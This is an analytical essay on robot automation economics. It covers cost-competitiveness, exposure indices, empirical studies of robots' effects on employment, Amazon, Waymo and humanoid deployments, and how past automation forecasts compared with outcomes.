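An employer who runs a robot 20 hours a day needs 20 hours of work for it. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in a study of computer vision, software that recognises what a camera sees. For about 1,000 vision tasks in some 800 US occupations, they compared the wages employers pay for each task with the cost of building, deploying and maintaining a system to do it. Thompson (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that only 23% of those wages were for tasks worth automating at the costs of the time.

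Thompson argues that the cost of building a system hardly depends on how much labour it saves. His example is a bakery that could use a camera to spot spoiled ingredients. Suppose that the system costs $60,000 a year, that the check takes 5% of each baker's time, and that a baker costs $50,000 a year. The system saves $2,500 a year per baker, so it saves money only in a bakery with more than 24 bakers. A corner shop with five bakers would spend $60,000 to save $12,500. An exposure index gives bakers the same score whatever the size of their bakery.

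Costs also vary from task to task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the complexity of more than 420 O\*NET tasks exposed to computer vision by counting how many separate judgements the software must make and how many possible answers each has. One task might need 20 judgements, each with the answer "working" or "not working", while identifying animals for zoologists might need one judgement with 500 possible answers. The paper then scales the result by the share of the task that depends on seeing. A similar estimate for robots would need the number of objects, movements and layouts involved, which O\*NET mostly doesn't record.

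Robots are harder to scale than language models. Thompson points out that a company can start using a general-purpose language model for far less than it would spend building its own vision system. Robot makers can copy their software just as easily, but as 中村 notes, someone has to build, install and maintain each robot. Leaving cost out of an exposure index is therefore a bigger omission for robots than for language models.

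*The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), by Suzanne Berger and Ben Armstrong of the MIT Industrial Performance Center, contrasts the popular fear that robots will displace factory workers with conditions in most American plants, particularly small and medium-sized ones. MIT researchers visited 34 companies with 500 or fewer employees in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, and found only one that had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, according to Aeppel's Reuters report *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*. The co-owner of a 55-person machine shop told Aeppel that robots suit big factories that make the same thing over and over, but are "not for us".

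Armstrong said slightly under 10% of US manufacturers had industrial robots in 2022, MIT Sloan reports, and blamed the low share on design limitations, workforce challenges and high integration costs. Integration means fitting the robot to its surroundings with a gripper, a safety fence, programming and changes to the line. A plant pays much of this cost once per task, however many parts the robot makes. A machinist in a shop that changes products every week is therefore better protected from replacement than one in a car-parts plant, although both have the same occupation code.

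US Census data quoted in *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter essay, show robots in 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer and in 41% of plants with a thousand or more. This gap does not by itself show that small plants use fewer robots per worker, because a large plant has more places where a single robot could be used. If every group of five workers had an independent 1.6% chance of having a robot, 96% of thousand-worker plants would have at least one. The factory visits are better evidence for the role of scale because the owners gave their reasons.

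The consultancy Thunder Said Energy reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about cost. In its case studies, an industrial robot cost $130,000 to deploy on average and paid for itself in a year and a half, and each $100,000 of spending replaced one full-time job. It concludes that the main limit is what robots can do, not what they cost. But companies that expected to lose money on a robot mostly did not buy one, so the case studies leave them out. Robots could therefore be very profitable in the workplaces studied and still lose money in most others.

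Minevich describes a "Labor-as-a-Service" model, in which the customer pays for completed work instead of buying equipment. This would spare a small plant the large upfront payment, but a seller who bears the cost of idle hours will charge more to a plant that needs the robot for only two hours a day.

### What the 0.3% measures

BLS counts about 154 million employees in the US, so 0.3% of working time is roughly the work of 460,000 people. This share includes only work that people still do. Employers long ago gave robots many of the jobs where robots were clearly cheaper, such as much of the spot welding in car factories, and those hours are no longer counted. If every employer bought a robot as soon as it became cheaper than a person, the share would stay close to zero however much work robots took over. The 0.3% therefore measures work that employers could profitably automate but have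 not yet, so it is consistent with Thunder Said Energy's short payback times.

Robots compete with people on cost in some work, including packing, but not across a welder's whole job. According to 최, a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as a person. A shop with enough long, straight welds could still buy a robot for those and keep fewer welders for everything else. A cost estimate for the whole job can therefore make substitution look further away than it is for the easiest part.

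The cost estimates are also uncertain. Claude assessed the costs, as it did the capabilities, and 中村 emphasises that nobody measured them in workplaces. Citing Anthropic's sensitivity figure, 최 reports that the cost-competitive share would rise from 0.3% to 0.8% if robots became 20% cheaper. The share would already be 0.8% if Claude had overestimated costs by 25%, because true costs would then be 20% below the estimate. An error of that size is easy to imagine in a calculation with five cost items. But for the share to be 10% today, Claude would have to have overestimated costs more than threefold, so the finding that robots are too expensive for most work is much more secure than the exact figure.

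### How long a 70% price fall would take

Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, which 최 gives as about 3% a year. Forty years at that rate cut the price by about 70%, since 0.97⁴⁰ is roughly 0.30. The waiting time at any other rate follows from

T = ln(1 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (ln(1 + w) − ln(1 − g))

where T is the number of years, g is the yearly fall in robot costs and w is the yearly rise in wages, with general inflation removed from both. Wages enter the formula because an employer compares the robot with a person, so a 1% pay rise helps the robot about as much as a 1% price cut.

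| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years to 10%, constant wages | Years to 10%, wages rising 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 60 |
| 3% | 40 | 30 |
| 6% | 19 | 17 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 12% | 9 | 9 |

The estimated wait until robots cost less than human labour ranges from over a century to under a decade, even though the assumed rates of change all seem modest. Wage growth matters most when robot prices fall slowly. It shortens the wait by ten years if prices fall 3% a year, but by less than one year if they fall 12% a year.

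中村 reports that Anthropic also modelled faster progress while holding wages and the content of jobs fixed. The wage assumption matters because, if robots started to undercut packers, some packers would accept lower pay to keep their jobs. A 10% wage cut would offset about three and a half years of robot price falls at 3% a year. Employers would also redesign jobs around the robots, which would make substitution more likely.

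The table also assumes that robots' abilities stay the same. By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work that is beyond robots has shrunk by about 2% a year. The physical work they still can't do fills about 12% of all working hours, so at the historical pace robots would become able to do roughly another quarter of a percentage point of working hours in the first year, and about seven points over 40 years. Most of this work would probably be expensive for robots to do at first.

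### Evidence for slow and fast falls in cost

Estimates of how fast robot prices fall vary. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that prices had fallen by about 10% a year for decades, and they quoted a forecast that prices would halve within ten years, which implies a fall of nearly 7% a year. The economist Daisuke Adachi used Japan Robot Association records to track robot costs by occupation from 1992 to 2007. Costs did not fall at all for some occupations and fell by as much as 150% for others. A price cannot fall by more than 100%, so the 150% figure must be in logarithmic terms, equivalent to a fall of about 78%, or roughly 10% a year.

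A single rate for the whole economy hides this variation, and robots could become cheaper than workers in a few large occupations decades before they do in the average one. Part of the gap between 3% and 10% may also arise because some estimates track the price of robot arms and others track the cost of working installations, which falls more slowly. In the worked example, the robot accounts for a third of the yearly cost, so a 10% fall in its price lowers the total by only 3.3%.

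New kinds of robot could become cheaper faster than old ones because manufacturers learn as they produce more. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. A 70% fall takes ln(0.30) ÷ ln(1 − learning rate) doublings.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Increase in total production |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 | about 2,800-fold |
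| 15% | 7.4 | 170-fold |
| 25% | 4.2 | 18-fold |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody can yet know the learning rate for humanoids. Manufacturers have already made millions of conventional robot arms, so increasing that total 170-fold would take a very long time. A company that has built 2,000 humanoids would reach the same multiple at 340,000, a small number beside annual car production. A 3% trend drawn mostly from mature machines may therefore be a poor forecast for newer ones.

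Humanoids are at an early stage. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, Minevich reports, about as many as 33 people work in a year. The company had net sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Its $400,000 figure is its own projection for a future robot, and Roland Berger's $2 an hour describes running costs at volume, so neither is an observed price for replacing a worker. Armstrong doubts that humanoids will ever suit car factories. "Humanoids are a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem," he told The New York Times, according to MIT News. A wheeled cart or a fixed arm often does the same job, which is a reason not to treat the price of humanoids as the price of automation.

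Losses like Agility's raise the possibility that a maker with patient investors could sell robots for less than they cost to build and support, hoping to earn the money back later. Employers respond to the price they pay, so some substitution could happen before the full cost of a robot falls below that of a worker. That substitution might reverse if investors stopped covering the losses.

Better software could lower costs faster than cheaper hardware. Doubling a robot's speed halves the cost of its work, the same reduction as 23 years of price falls at 3% a year. A company can also install new software on robots it already owns. Robot software was improving quickly on Playground's benchmarks by late 2026, although the robots remained slow.

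Unreliable robots cost more to use because people have to supervise them. Suppose a person packs an item in ten seconds but needs a minute to sort things out when a robot fails. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time causes an average of 12 seconds of human work per item, which is more than packing it by hand. At 99% it causes 0.6 seconds, and the employer saves 94% of the labour. Nearly all the economic value comes from raising the success rate from a level that is good enough for a demonstration to one that justifies buying the robot. Thompson says of AI generally that moving from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

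Software that makes a robot faster helps only if the employer can use the extra output. If a machine has a 40-second cycle, loading it in 20 seconds gains the employer nothing unless the robot can serve a second machine in between. Faster work also does little for an employer whose main expense is installation, unless the software makes installation cheaper too, for example by letting a warehouse worker show the robot a new task so that the employer doesn't have to pay an engineer to program it.

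### Why exposure scores do not move with the price

Changes in robot prices do not affect most exposure indices. If the cost of a driverless forklift fell by 70% next year, the operator's language-model score would stay at about 0.06. The high robot score from Sartor and colleagues, whose rater ignored cost, would also stay the same, as would Anthropic's 34%. Only Anthropic's cost-competitive share would change, rising from 0.3% to 10% if all other robots had the same price fall.

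An exposure index can include price in its definition of exposure. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates exposure from 0 to 3 according to whether available technology can take over or reorganise a substantial part of a task "at sufficient quality, reliability, and effective cost". The researchers rate each task separately for each country, which makes sense because a robot that saves money where wages are high may not do so where they are low. They also record whether a task's exposure leads to substitution and, since conventional robots and software automate many tasks without AI, whether AI is central to the technology. An occupation can therefore score high because of embodied systems, which is not possible in the language-model indices.

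Combining cost and ability in one rating hides how close a task is to the threshold for substitution. A robot that can do the work at 1.2 times the wage would fall short, as would one that cannot do the work at all, even though a 17% price fall would bring the first to the threshold and the second would still need new technology.

Index makers could instead publish the fall in robot costs at which a machine would match the worker:

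break-even fall = 1 − (worker's cost ÷ robot's cost per worker-equivalent)

For the parcel-sorting robot in the worked example, the break-even fall is 1 − 60 ÷ 88, or 32%. For a welder's whole job it is about 80%. The measure can also distinguish between jobs with the same robot exposure score. If a robot costs $60,000 per worker-equivalent in two such occupations, it is cheaper than a driver who costs $75,000 but more expensive than a packer who costs $45,000. Robot exposure is highest in low-paid jobs, so a ranking by break-even fall could look quite different from a ranking by exposure. It would need updating often, and it would have to state a workplace size, since a corner bakery and a bread factory have different break-even points.

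### Whether the omission matters yet

The strongest argument for ignoring robots for now is that the share is 0.3%, so adding price-adjusted robot exposure to an index today would change the scores of only a few occupations. On past trends, the 20% price fall that raises the share to 0.8% would take about seven years. Employers would then need more time to buy and install the machines, and small plants would mostly go without. Someone choosing a one-year training course would lose little by treating a forklift licence as safe from robots, and a government that based its retraining programme on language-model scores would make few mistakes from leaving out robots before the mid-2030s.

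This argument is sound within its limits, and it would hold even if Anthropic's estimates were fairly far off. But it depends on costs continuing to fall slowly, and an index with no price term won't show when they start falling faster.

The cost-competitive share can also grow in jumps, because wages within an occupation tend to be similar and many employers therefore reach the break-even point at about the same time. O\*NET counted 770,800 forklift and industrial truck operators in 2023, about 0.5% of US employees. If driverless forklifts became slightly cheaper than these operators, the national share would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8% with no change in any other occupation, assuming that none of the operators' work is already in the 0.3%. Differences in scale would make the jump more gradual, since a warehouse with 80 forklifts breaks even well before a builders' yard with one.

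Anthropic's estimates imply this kind of acceleration even if costs fall at a constant 3% a year. The share grows by about 0.07 percentage points a year as it rises from 0.3% to 0.8%, then by an average of 0.29 points a year until it reaches 10%. At the later pace, work equivalent to that of some 440,000 people becomes cheaper to automate each year. If costs fell by 12% a year instead, that figure would be about 1.8 million, and the slow first phase would last less than two years. Policymakers who waited for the share to become noticeable would have little time left to prepare.

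The index reader's time horizon also matters. If robot costs fell 3% a year and wages stayed constant, robots would take about 53 years to match the cost of a welder's whole job. A 20-year-old who trains as a welder today would have retired by then. At 6% a year, the welder would be 46 when the costs matched, and at 12% about 33.

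## Studies of robots already at work

Robots became cheaper than people at some factory tasks decades ago, so economists can measure the effects on workers instead of forecasting them. The best-known studies found that robots lowered employment in the United States, moved jobs from factories to services in Germany, and raised employment in Japan. Nearly all of this research is about robot arms in factories, and there is much less evidence on the machines that now move around warehouses and roads.

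### Exposure by place instead of by job

Few governments record where companies install robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes the number of robots by country and industry. Economists work out how many probably went to each region by assuming that an industry adds robots at the same rate everywhere:

regional exposure = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

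Here s is an industry's share of the region's jobs at the start of the period, and g is the number of robots the industry added nationally per thousand workers.

Suppose carmakers added 40 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 8 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2% would have an exposure of 0.8. If employment grew by 3% in the first town and 5% in the second, each additional robot per thousand workers would be associated with about 0.3 percentage points less growth (2 ÷ 7.2). Real studies compare hundreds of regions and adjust for differences in age, education and foreign competition.

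Everyone in the car town has the same regional exposure, including the hairdressers, while an occupational index gives assemblers the same score wherever they live. Regional exposure counts robots that companies have bought, so it already reflects price and reliability, which Sartor and colleagues told their rater to ignore. Construction is the most exposed job family on their index, but a town full of construction workers would have almost no regional exposure, because construction companies have bought few robots.

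A struggling industry might buy robots and cut jobs for the same reason. To separate the effect of robots from that of other causes, economists predict a country's robot use from robot adoption in the same industries abroad. A slump at US carmakers does not make Swedish carmakers buy robots, so the part of US adoption that follows the Swedish pattern is more likely to come from better technology. The method fails if another shock, such as cheap imports, hit the same industries in every rich country at once, so researchers also adjust for trade.

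### The US, Europe and Japan

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this method to 722 US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77%. They estimate that the national losses were smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. The national figures are less certain because they depend on a model of trade between regions.

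Zones that later received many robots had shown no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline. The total loss was modest, at roughly one job in 300, because the US added about one robot per thousand workers over the study period and 3.3 jobs were lost per robot.

Assembly and other routine manual jobs fell most, but Acemoglu and Restrepo also found losses in construction, shops and personal services. They explain that people who lose factory pay spend less locally. A hairdresser can therefore lose work because of factory robots, and no occupational index would show this, whether it rates exposure to robots or to language models.

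Some people who lose work also drop out of the unemployment figures. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research by Di Giacomo and Lerch, who found that some workers displaced by robots receive disability benefits. A study that tracks only unemployment, as Anthropic's study of observed exposure did, would miss them.

Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 in *Robots at work*. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or around 5% over the period, and lowered the prices of what the industries sold. They found no significant fall in total employment, but the share of low-skilled workers fell. Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* adds that middle-skilled workers also lost some hours and high-skilled workers were unaffected.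 A comparison between industries would mostly miss job losses in the shops around a factory, so these results do not directly contradict the US ones.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used the same regional method to study 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. The average area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, several times the US increase, yet total employment barely changed.

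| Type of job | Change per additional robot |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, routine | −2.3 |
| Manufacturing, other | +0.6 |
| Outside manufacturing | +2.0 |
| **All jobs** | **+0.3** |

Most of the gain came in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. But neither the overall loss in manufacturing nor the gain outside it is at least two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold, so the evidence that jobs moved is weaker than it looks in the table.

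The German social security records follow individuals, so they also show who adjusted. Factory workers in exposed areas became more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a new and better-paid role. Young people starting work found fewer factory jobs and went into services instead, and more went to university. Workers who had to leave their employer lost earnings. Employers can therefore stop hiring newcomers into an occupation while laying off hardly anyone in it.

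*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses robot prices rather than relying only on counts. Japanese records from 1978 to 2017 give the price of each kind of robot. Welding robots, which carmakers use heavily, became much cheaper, while the assembly robots used in electronics fell less in price. The study calculates a robot price for each industry from the mix of robots it initially used, then compares industries whose prices fell by different amounts.

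"Robots and Employment: Evidence from Japan, 1978–2017" found that a 1% fall in robot prices led industries to use 1.54% more robots and employ 0.44% more people. Across regions, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, while the paper gives a figure of −1.6% for the US. A boom in car sales could have pushed up both hiring and robot prices, but the results held when the paper used export prices and when it excluded the industries that buy the most robots.

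The Japanese estimate may not hold for large price changes or new machines. Anthropic expects a 70% price fall to make a tenth of US work cheaper to automate. Taken literally, the Japanese estimate implies that this fall would raise employment in the affected industries by about 70%. More jobs can also come with lower pay. Using US data, Adachi (2023) found in *Robots and Wage Polarization* that a 10% fall in the cost of robots goes with 1.2% lower wages in production and transport jobs.

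### Why the studies disagree

All four studies are consistent with one account, in which robots take over tasks but also cut costs, and lower costs can raise sales enough to create other work. The result depends on how much cheaper the robots are. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the saving is

saving = 1 − (robot's cost for a task ÷ worker's cost for the same task)

If a worker costs $60,000 a year and a robot does the same work for $57,000, the saving is 5%. If the robot costs $20,000, the saving is 67%. The worker loses the task in both cases, but only the second robot lowers costs enough to increase sales much. Robots that are barely cheaper than people may therefore destroy the most jobs per robot installed. This is worrying for occupations such as packing and driving, where robots might become cheaper than workers in many workplaces at about the same time.

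*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) uses US plant records from 1992 to 2021 and finds that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average.

Competition between companies explains another part of the disagreement. Studies of individual companies usually find that those that buy robots go on to hire, which seems to contradict the US regional results, but both can be true. In an invented example, two companies each employ 100 people and sell 100 units. Company A buys robots, needs 30% less labour per unit and cuts its price.

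| | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, with robots | 160 | 112 |
| Company B, without | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **220** | **172** |

A has hired 12 people and total sales are up by 10%, but there are 28 fewer jobs overall. If B's sales stayed at 60 units, A would have to sell 200 to keep 200 people in work, which would mean the whole market growing by 30%.

Researchers have found in several countries that firms with robots grow while those without them shrink. Acemoglu told the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) that French companies with robots grew at their competitors' expense, and that the overall effect on jobs was negative and similar to that in the US. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) found that US plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 ended up with about 15% more employees than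 similar plants that did not, while plants without robots lost workers.

Some companies also buy robots because they are already growing. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* uses French data from 1994 to 2013 to separate the effect of growth on jobs from the effect of automation. Rising demand led companies to both import robots and hire people, but greater exposure to automation for reasons unrelated to demand led to job losses.

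If the competitor is abroad, the lost jobs are abroad too, which may be part of why exporting countries look better. Dauth and colleagues found that the German gains in services came from robots in the car industry, and they suggest that Germany's large car exports increased the productivity gains. Japan also adopted robots unusually early and made its own, as the Japanese research institute RIETI notes, so some of the work of building them stayed in the country.

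Institutions also matter. Job losses in German manufacturing were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. German employers generally cannot lay people off as easily as American employers can, so they have more reason to find displaced workers other roles.

### Results for individual workers and across studies

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed 333,000 Dutch workers from 2009 to 2020. Companies that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people than similar companies. At the adopting companies, blue-collar workers in routine jobs earned about 5.4% less after adoption, while other workers earned 3.4% more. About half or more of each gap arose because adopting companies employed different people to begin with, and for the same person over time, the changes were about −1% and +1.5%. The study counts a company as an adopter once it has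 imported about €2,500 worth of robots. This low threshold may have made the effects look smaller than they are.

The researchers identified the workers at risk in three ways, one of which was an older index of how easily robots could replace each occupation. All three gave the same pattern. This supports rating occupations by how easily robots could replace them. Such ratings seem to identify the workers who lose when a company automates, but they do not predict whether total employment will fall.

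Reviews that pool many studies find that robots have small average effects on employment and wages. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. workers*, combined 644 employment estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal overall relationship between robots and employment, with negative effects in the US, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average wage effect close to zero. It also found signs that studies of the US were more likely to report negative results, so the literature may somewhat overstate the harm there.

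The negative effects in middle-skilled jobs do not match Sartor and colleagues' index well, since its scores are highest in low-paid work. Factory robots mostly replaced people in reasonably paid production jobs, partly because those jobs were in structured environments and partly because higher wages made a robot worth buying.

An average near zero can also combine large losses for some workers with gains for others, as in Germany and the Netherlands. The optimistic account, in which lower costs create enough new demand to offset the jobs lost, requires robots to raise productivity substantially. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, examined more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found at best a small boost, with strong signs of publication bias toward positive results.

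It is unclear whether the effect on jobs gets worse as robots spread. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found that robots reduced employment in US commuting zones early in the period from 2005 to 2016 and increased it later. But Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Robots, ICT and employment*, found a less favourable pattern across 20 European countries between 1995 and 2020. Adding robots was associated with faster job growth in industries that had none in 1995. In industries that already had robots and invested heavily in computing, a typical increase in robots was associated with job growth 0.4 percentage points a year slower. This last finding is a correlation, and it rests on few cases because more than three-quarters of the observations began without any robots.

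### From factory arms to mobile machines

These studies provide little direct evidence about the machines in recent headlines. Bosone and colleagues note that the IFR's definition of an industrial robot excludes autonomous vehicles, so a driverless forklift or taxi would add nothing to regional exposure. The US data were also concentrated in a few industries, with 38% of robots in car making. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mostly about conventional industrial and logistics robots.

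The same mechanisms should apply to driverless taxis, because their operators can also cut fares, attract more passengers and take business from rivals, but the size of the effects will probably differ. A taxi ride can't be exported, so the drivers who lose business live in the same city as the robots. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about two-thirds of the cost of a factory robot pays for installation, programming and upkeep, mostly by local specialists. A vehicle that arrives ready to drive creates fewer of those jobs. And many German workers kept their jobs because their employer had other work for them, which a self-employed driver can't count on.

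*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* used regional differences in subsidies to study robots in Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots found it easier to keep staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. This result may not apply to a warehouse with plenty of applicants, because most care robots help with part of the work and Japan is short of care workers.

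Machines that learn may also spread faster than the robots in the older studies. A company can install new driving software on every vehicle it owns, for example, so adoption could take less than the 14 to 20 years over which those studies measured effects.

The newer cases below all fall mainly in one job family, transport and moving materials, which scores low for exposure to language models and high for exposure to robots.

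### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed one million robots, up from about 520,000 in 2022. Its total workforce hardly changed, at a little over 1.5 million, although it sold considerably more. This is consistent with robots replacing workers, but Amazon had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the pause in hiring would probably have happened without robots.

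The New York Times reported in October 2025 on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Executives had told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce flat while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and that it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season.

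These statements do not conflict, because seasonal hiring can continue while the permanent workforce stops growing, and the plans were about avoiding future hires. The 600,000 figure is also relative to how many people Amazon would employ if it automated less, so nobody will be able to count those jobs directly.

Figures for single sites are easier to interpret. The newspaper reported that a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which used about 1,000 robots, employed a quarter fewer people than it would have needed without automation. An internal analysis of a site near Atlanta with some 4,000 workers projected that after a refit it would handle 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, which would cut the labour per item by up to about 36% (1 − 0.7 ÷ 1.1). Amazon said the Atlanta projection could change.

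A language-model index would not have indicated this, but both robot indices rank warehouse jobs as highly exposed. As in Germany, the first people affected would be those who never get hired, and a study that compares employed workers before and after robots are introduced would not include them.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

Waymo had about 2,500 self-driving taxis in late 2025 and gave about 450,000 paid rides a week, or around 26 per car per day. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's rides would equal the work of about 5,600 drivers. The number of drivers displaced would be lower, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

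That is a small number in a country where hundreds of thousands of people drive passengers for money, but the cars are concentrated in a few cities. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in its San Francisco service area by spring 2025.

None of the robot studies above measures the effect on drivers, and their methods would be hard to apply to them. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, and the Dutch and German payroll records leave out the self-employed. Drivers can also lose income without losing their job, by waiting longer between passengers. Because Waymo launched in different cities at different times, researchers could compare the change in drivers' hourly earnings after each launch with the change over the same period in cities Waymo had not yet reached. Uber and Lyft hold the necessary records.

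Driverless trucks were at a much earlier stage. The developer Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with a handful of trucks. That autumn it passed 100,000 driverless miles, roughly the distance one long-haul driver covers in a year. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The observer did not drive, but a truck with a paid observer saves no labour. Driverless trucks therefore could not have had a measurable effect in 2025 on the roughly two million Americans who drive heavy trucks.

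Passenger and truck drivers both score low on language-model indices. Taken as evidence about automation, that score would have been misleading for a taxi driver in San Francisco but harmless, so far, for a trucker in Ohio. The robot indices give both jobs high scores, so they would have shown the taxi driver's exposure but not how it differed from the trucker's. Only data on where the vehicles operate can distinguish the two cases.

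### Humanoids

*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that robot makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with 18,500 in all of 2025. About 70% of the 2026 robots went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, and the other 30%, or some 7,500, went into real-world work. In 2025, about 16%, or 3,000, did. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026).

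Even the robots already deployed do little work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoid robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months. Sellers counts this among the leading deployments. It amounts to about 375 parts per working day, which a person loading one every 30 seconds would finish in about three hours. Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use, at a site in Georgia. Each deployment covers one task in one controlled area, and BMW describes its robots as a supplement to its existing automation.

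Employers pay about $500,000 for a trial of Digit, so companies use many of these robots to learn rather than to save on wages. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line in autumn 2026 and expects to start selling it to other companies around the end of 2027.

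Workers who load parts and carry totes would score close to zero on a language-model exposure index. Humanoid robots have posed little threat to their jobs so far, but fixed arms and wheeled robots are a bigger threat.

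## How past automation forecasts compared with outcomes

Researchers and journalists have warned for decades that machines would soon take over particular jobs. Most of the forecasts old enough to check overstated how much work would disappear and how soon. Forecasters were better at ranking occupations by risk, since those they rated as risky grew more slowly in the 2010s than those they rated as safe. Many of the false alarms were about manual jobs.

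### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if it gives an outcome and a date. Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could take over 47% of employment by about 2033, not that 47% of workers would lose their jobs. If driverless trucks can do most freight work by 2033 but hauliers still employ drivers, Frey and Osborne will have been right about trucking, though anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of layoffs will call it wrong.

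For a forecast of job losses, each occupation has one of four results:

| | Employment fell | Employment did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster flagged the job** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecaster did not flag the job** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

A fair score for a forecast counts both missed declines and false alarms, because a forecaster could avoid every miss by flagging all jobs, or every false alarm by flagging none.

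The number of false alarms also depends on how common steep declines are. Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), found that occupations holding 9% of US jobs in 1999 shrank by at least 25% per decade over the next 19 years. If a forecast flagged 47% of jobs as about to shrink that fast, and steep declines stayed as common as before, at most 9 of every 47 flagged jobs (19%) would do so, even if the forecast ranked jobs perfectly by risk. A forecast that large could be accurate only if the new technology made steep declines much more common than they were in the past.

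The result depends on whether the scorer counts occupations or jobs. About 15% of occupations shrank that steeply, but they held only 9% of jobs because steep declines are more common in small occupations. The median US occupation had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, compared with an average of 206,000.

The scorer also needs two comparisons. Population growth raises employment in most occupations, so flagged jobs have to be compared with other jobs over the same years. Some flagged jobs were shrinking before anyone flagged them, so the earlier trend matters too. With F for the growth of flagged jobs and U for the growth of unflagged ones:

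change in the gap = (F − U) after the forecast − (F − U) before it

Suppose flagged jobs grew by 2% in the decade before a forecast and shrank by 2% in the decade after it, while other jobs grew by 10% and then 6%. The flagged jobs trailed by 8 percentage points in both decades, so extending the old trend would have ranked the jobs just as well as the forecast did, even though the later gap makes the forecast look successful.

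### The 47% figure after a decade

Handel treats the 47% as a forecast that US jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years, or about 25% in each decade (0.75² is 0.56). US employment instead grew by 6.6% between 2008 and 2018. But this reading goes further than Frey and Osborne's own claim, and their second decade runs until 2033.

If the 47% estimate describes what machines can do, it may have been too low, since Anthropic estimates that tasks exposed to robots or language models take up about 80% of US working time. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure covers tasks rather than whole occupations. Still, the evidence against the 47% estimate is much more about job losses than technical ability.

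A more cautious estimate followed in 2018, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a 2012 adult skills survey to put the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 14%. The share ranged from 1.1% among chief executives and senior officials to 50.1% among food preparation assistants. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the best international check of automation forecasts, compares these estimates with employment growth in 38 occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019.

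Employment grew by 6% in the half of occupations that the OECD ranked as riskier and by 18% in the safer half. Only six occupations shrank. Five were in the riskier half, including clerical support workers, metal and machinery workers, and craft and printing workers. The sixth, sales workers, had a risk just below the average. The OECD therefore ranked only one shrinking occupation in the safer half, and it was not a manual job.

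The forecast produced false alarms. Food preparation assistants had the highest predicted risk, yet their numbers grew faster than those of any other occupation except information technology professionals. Assemblers had the third-highest predicted risk and grew faster than average.

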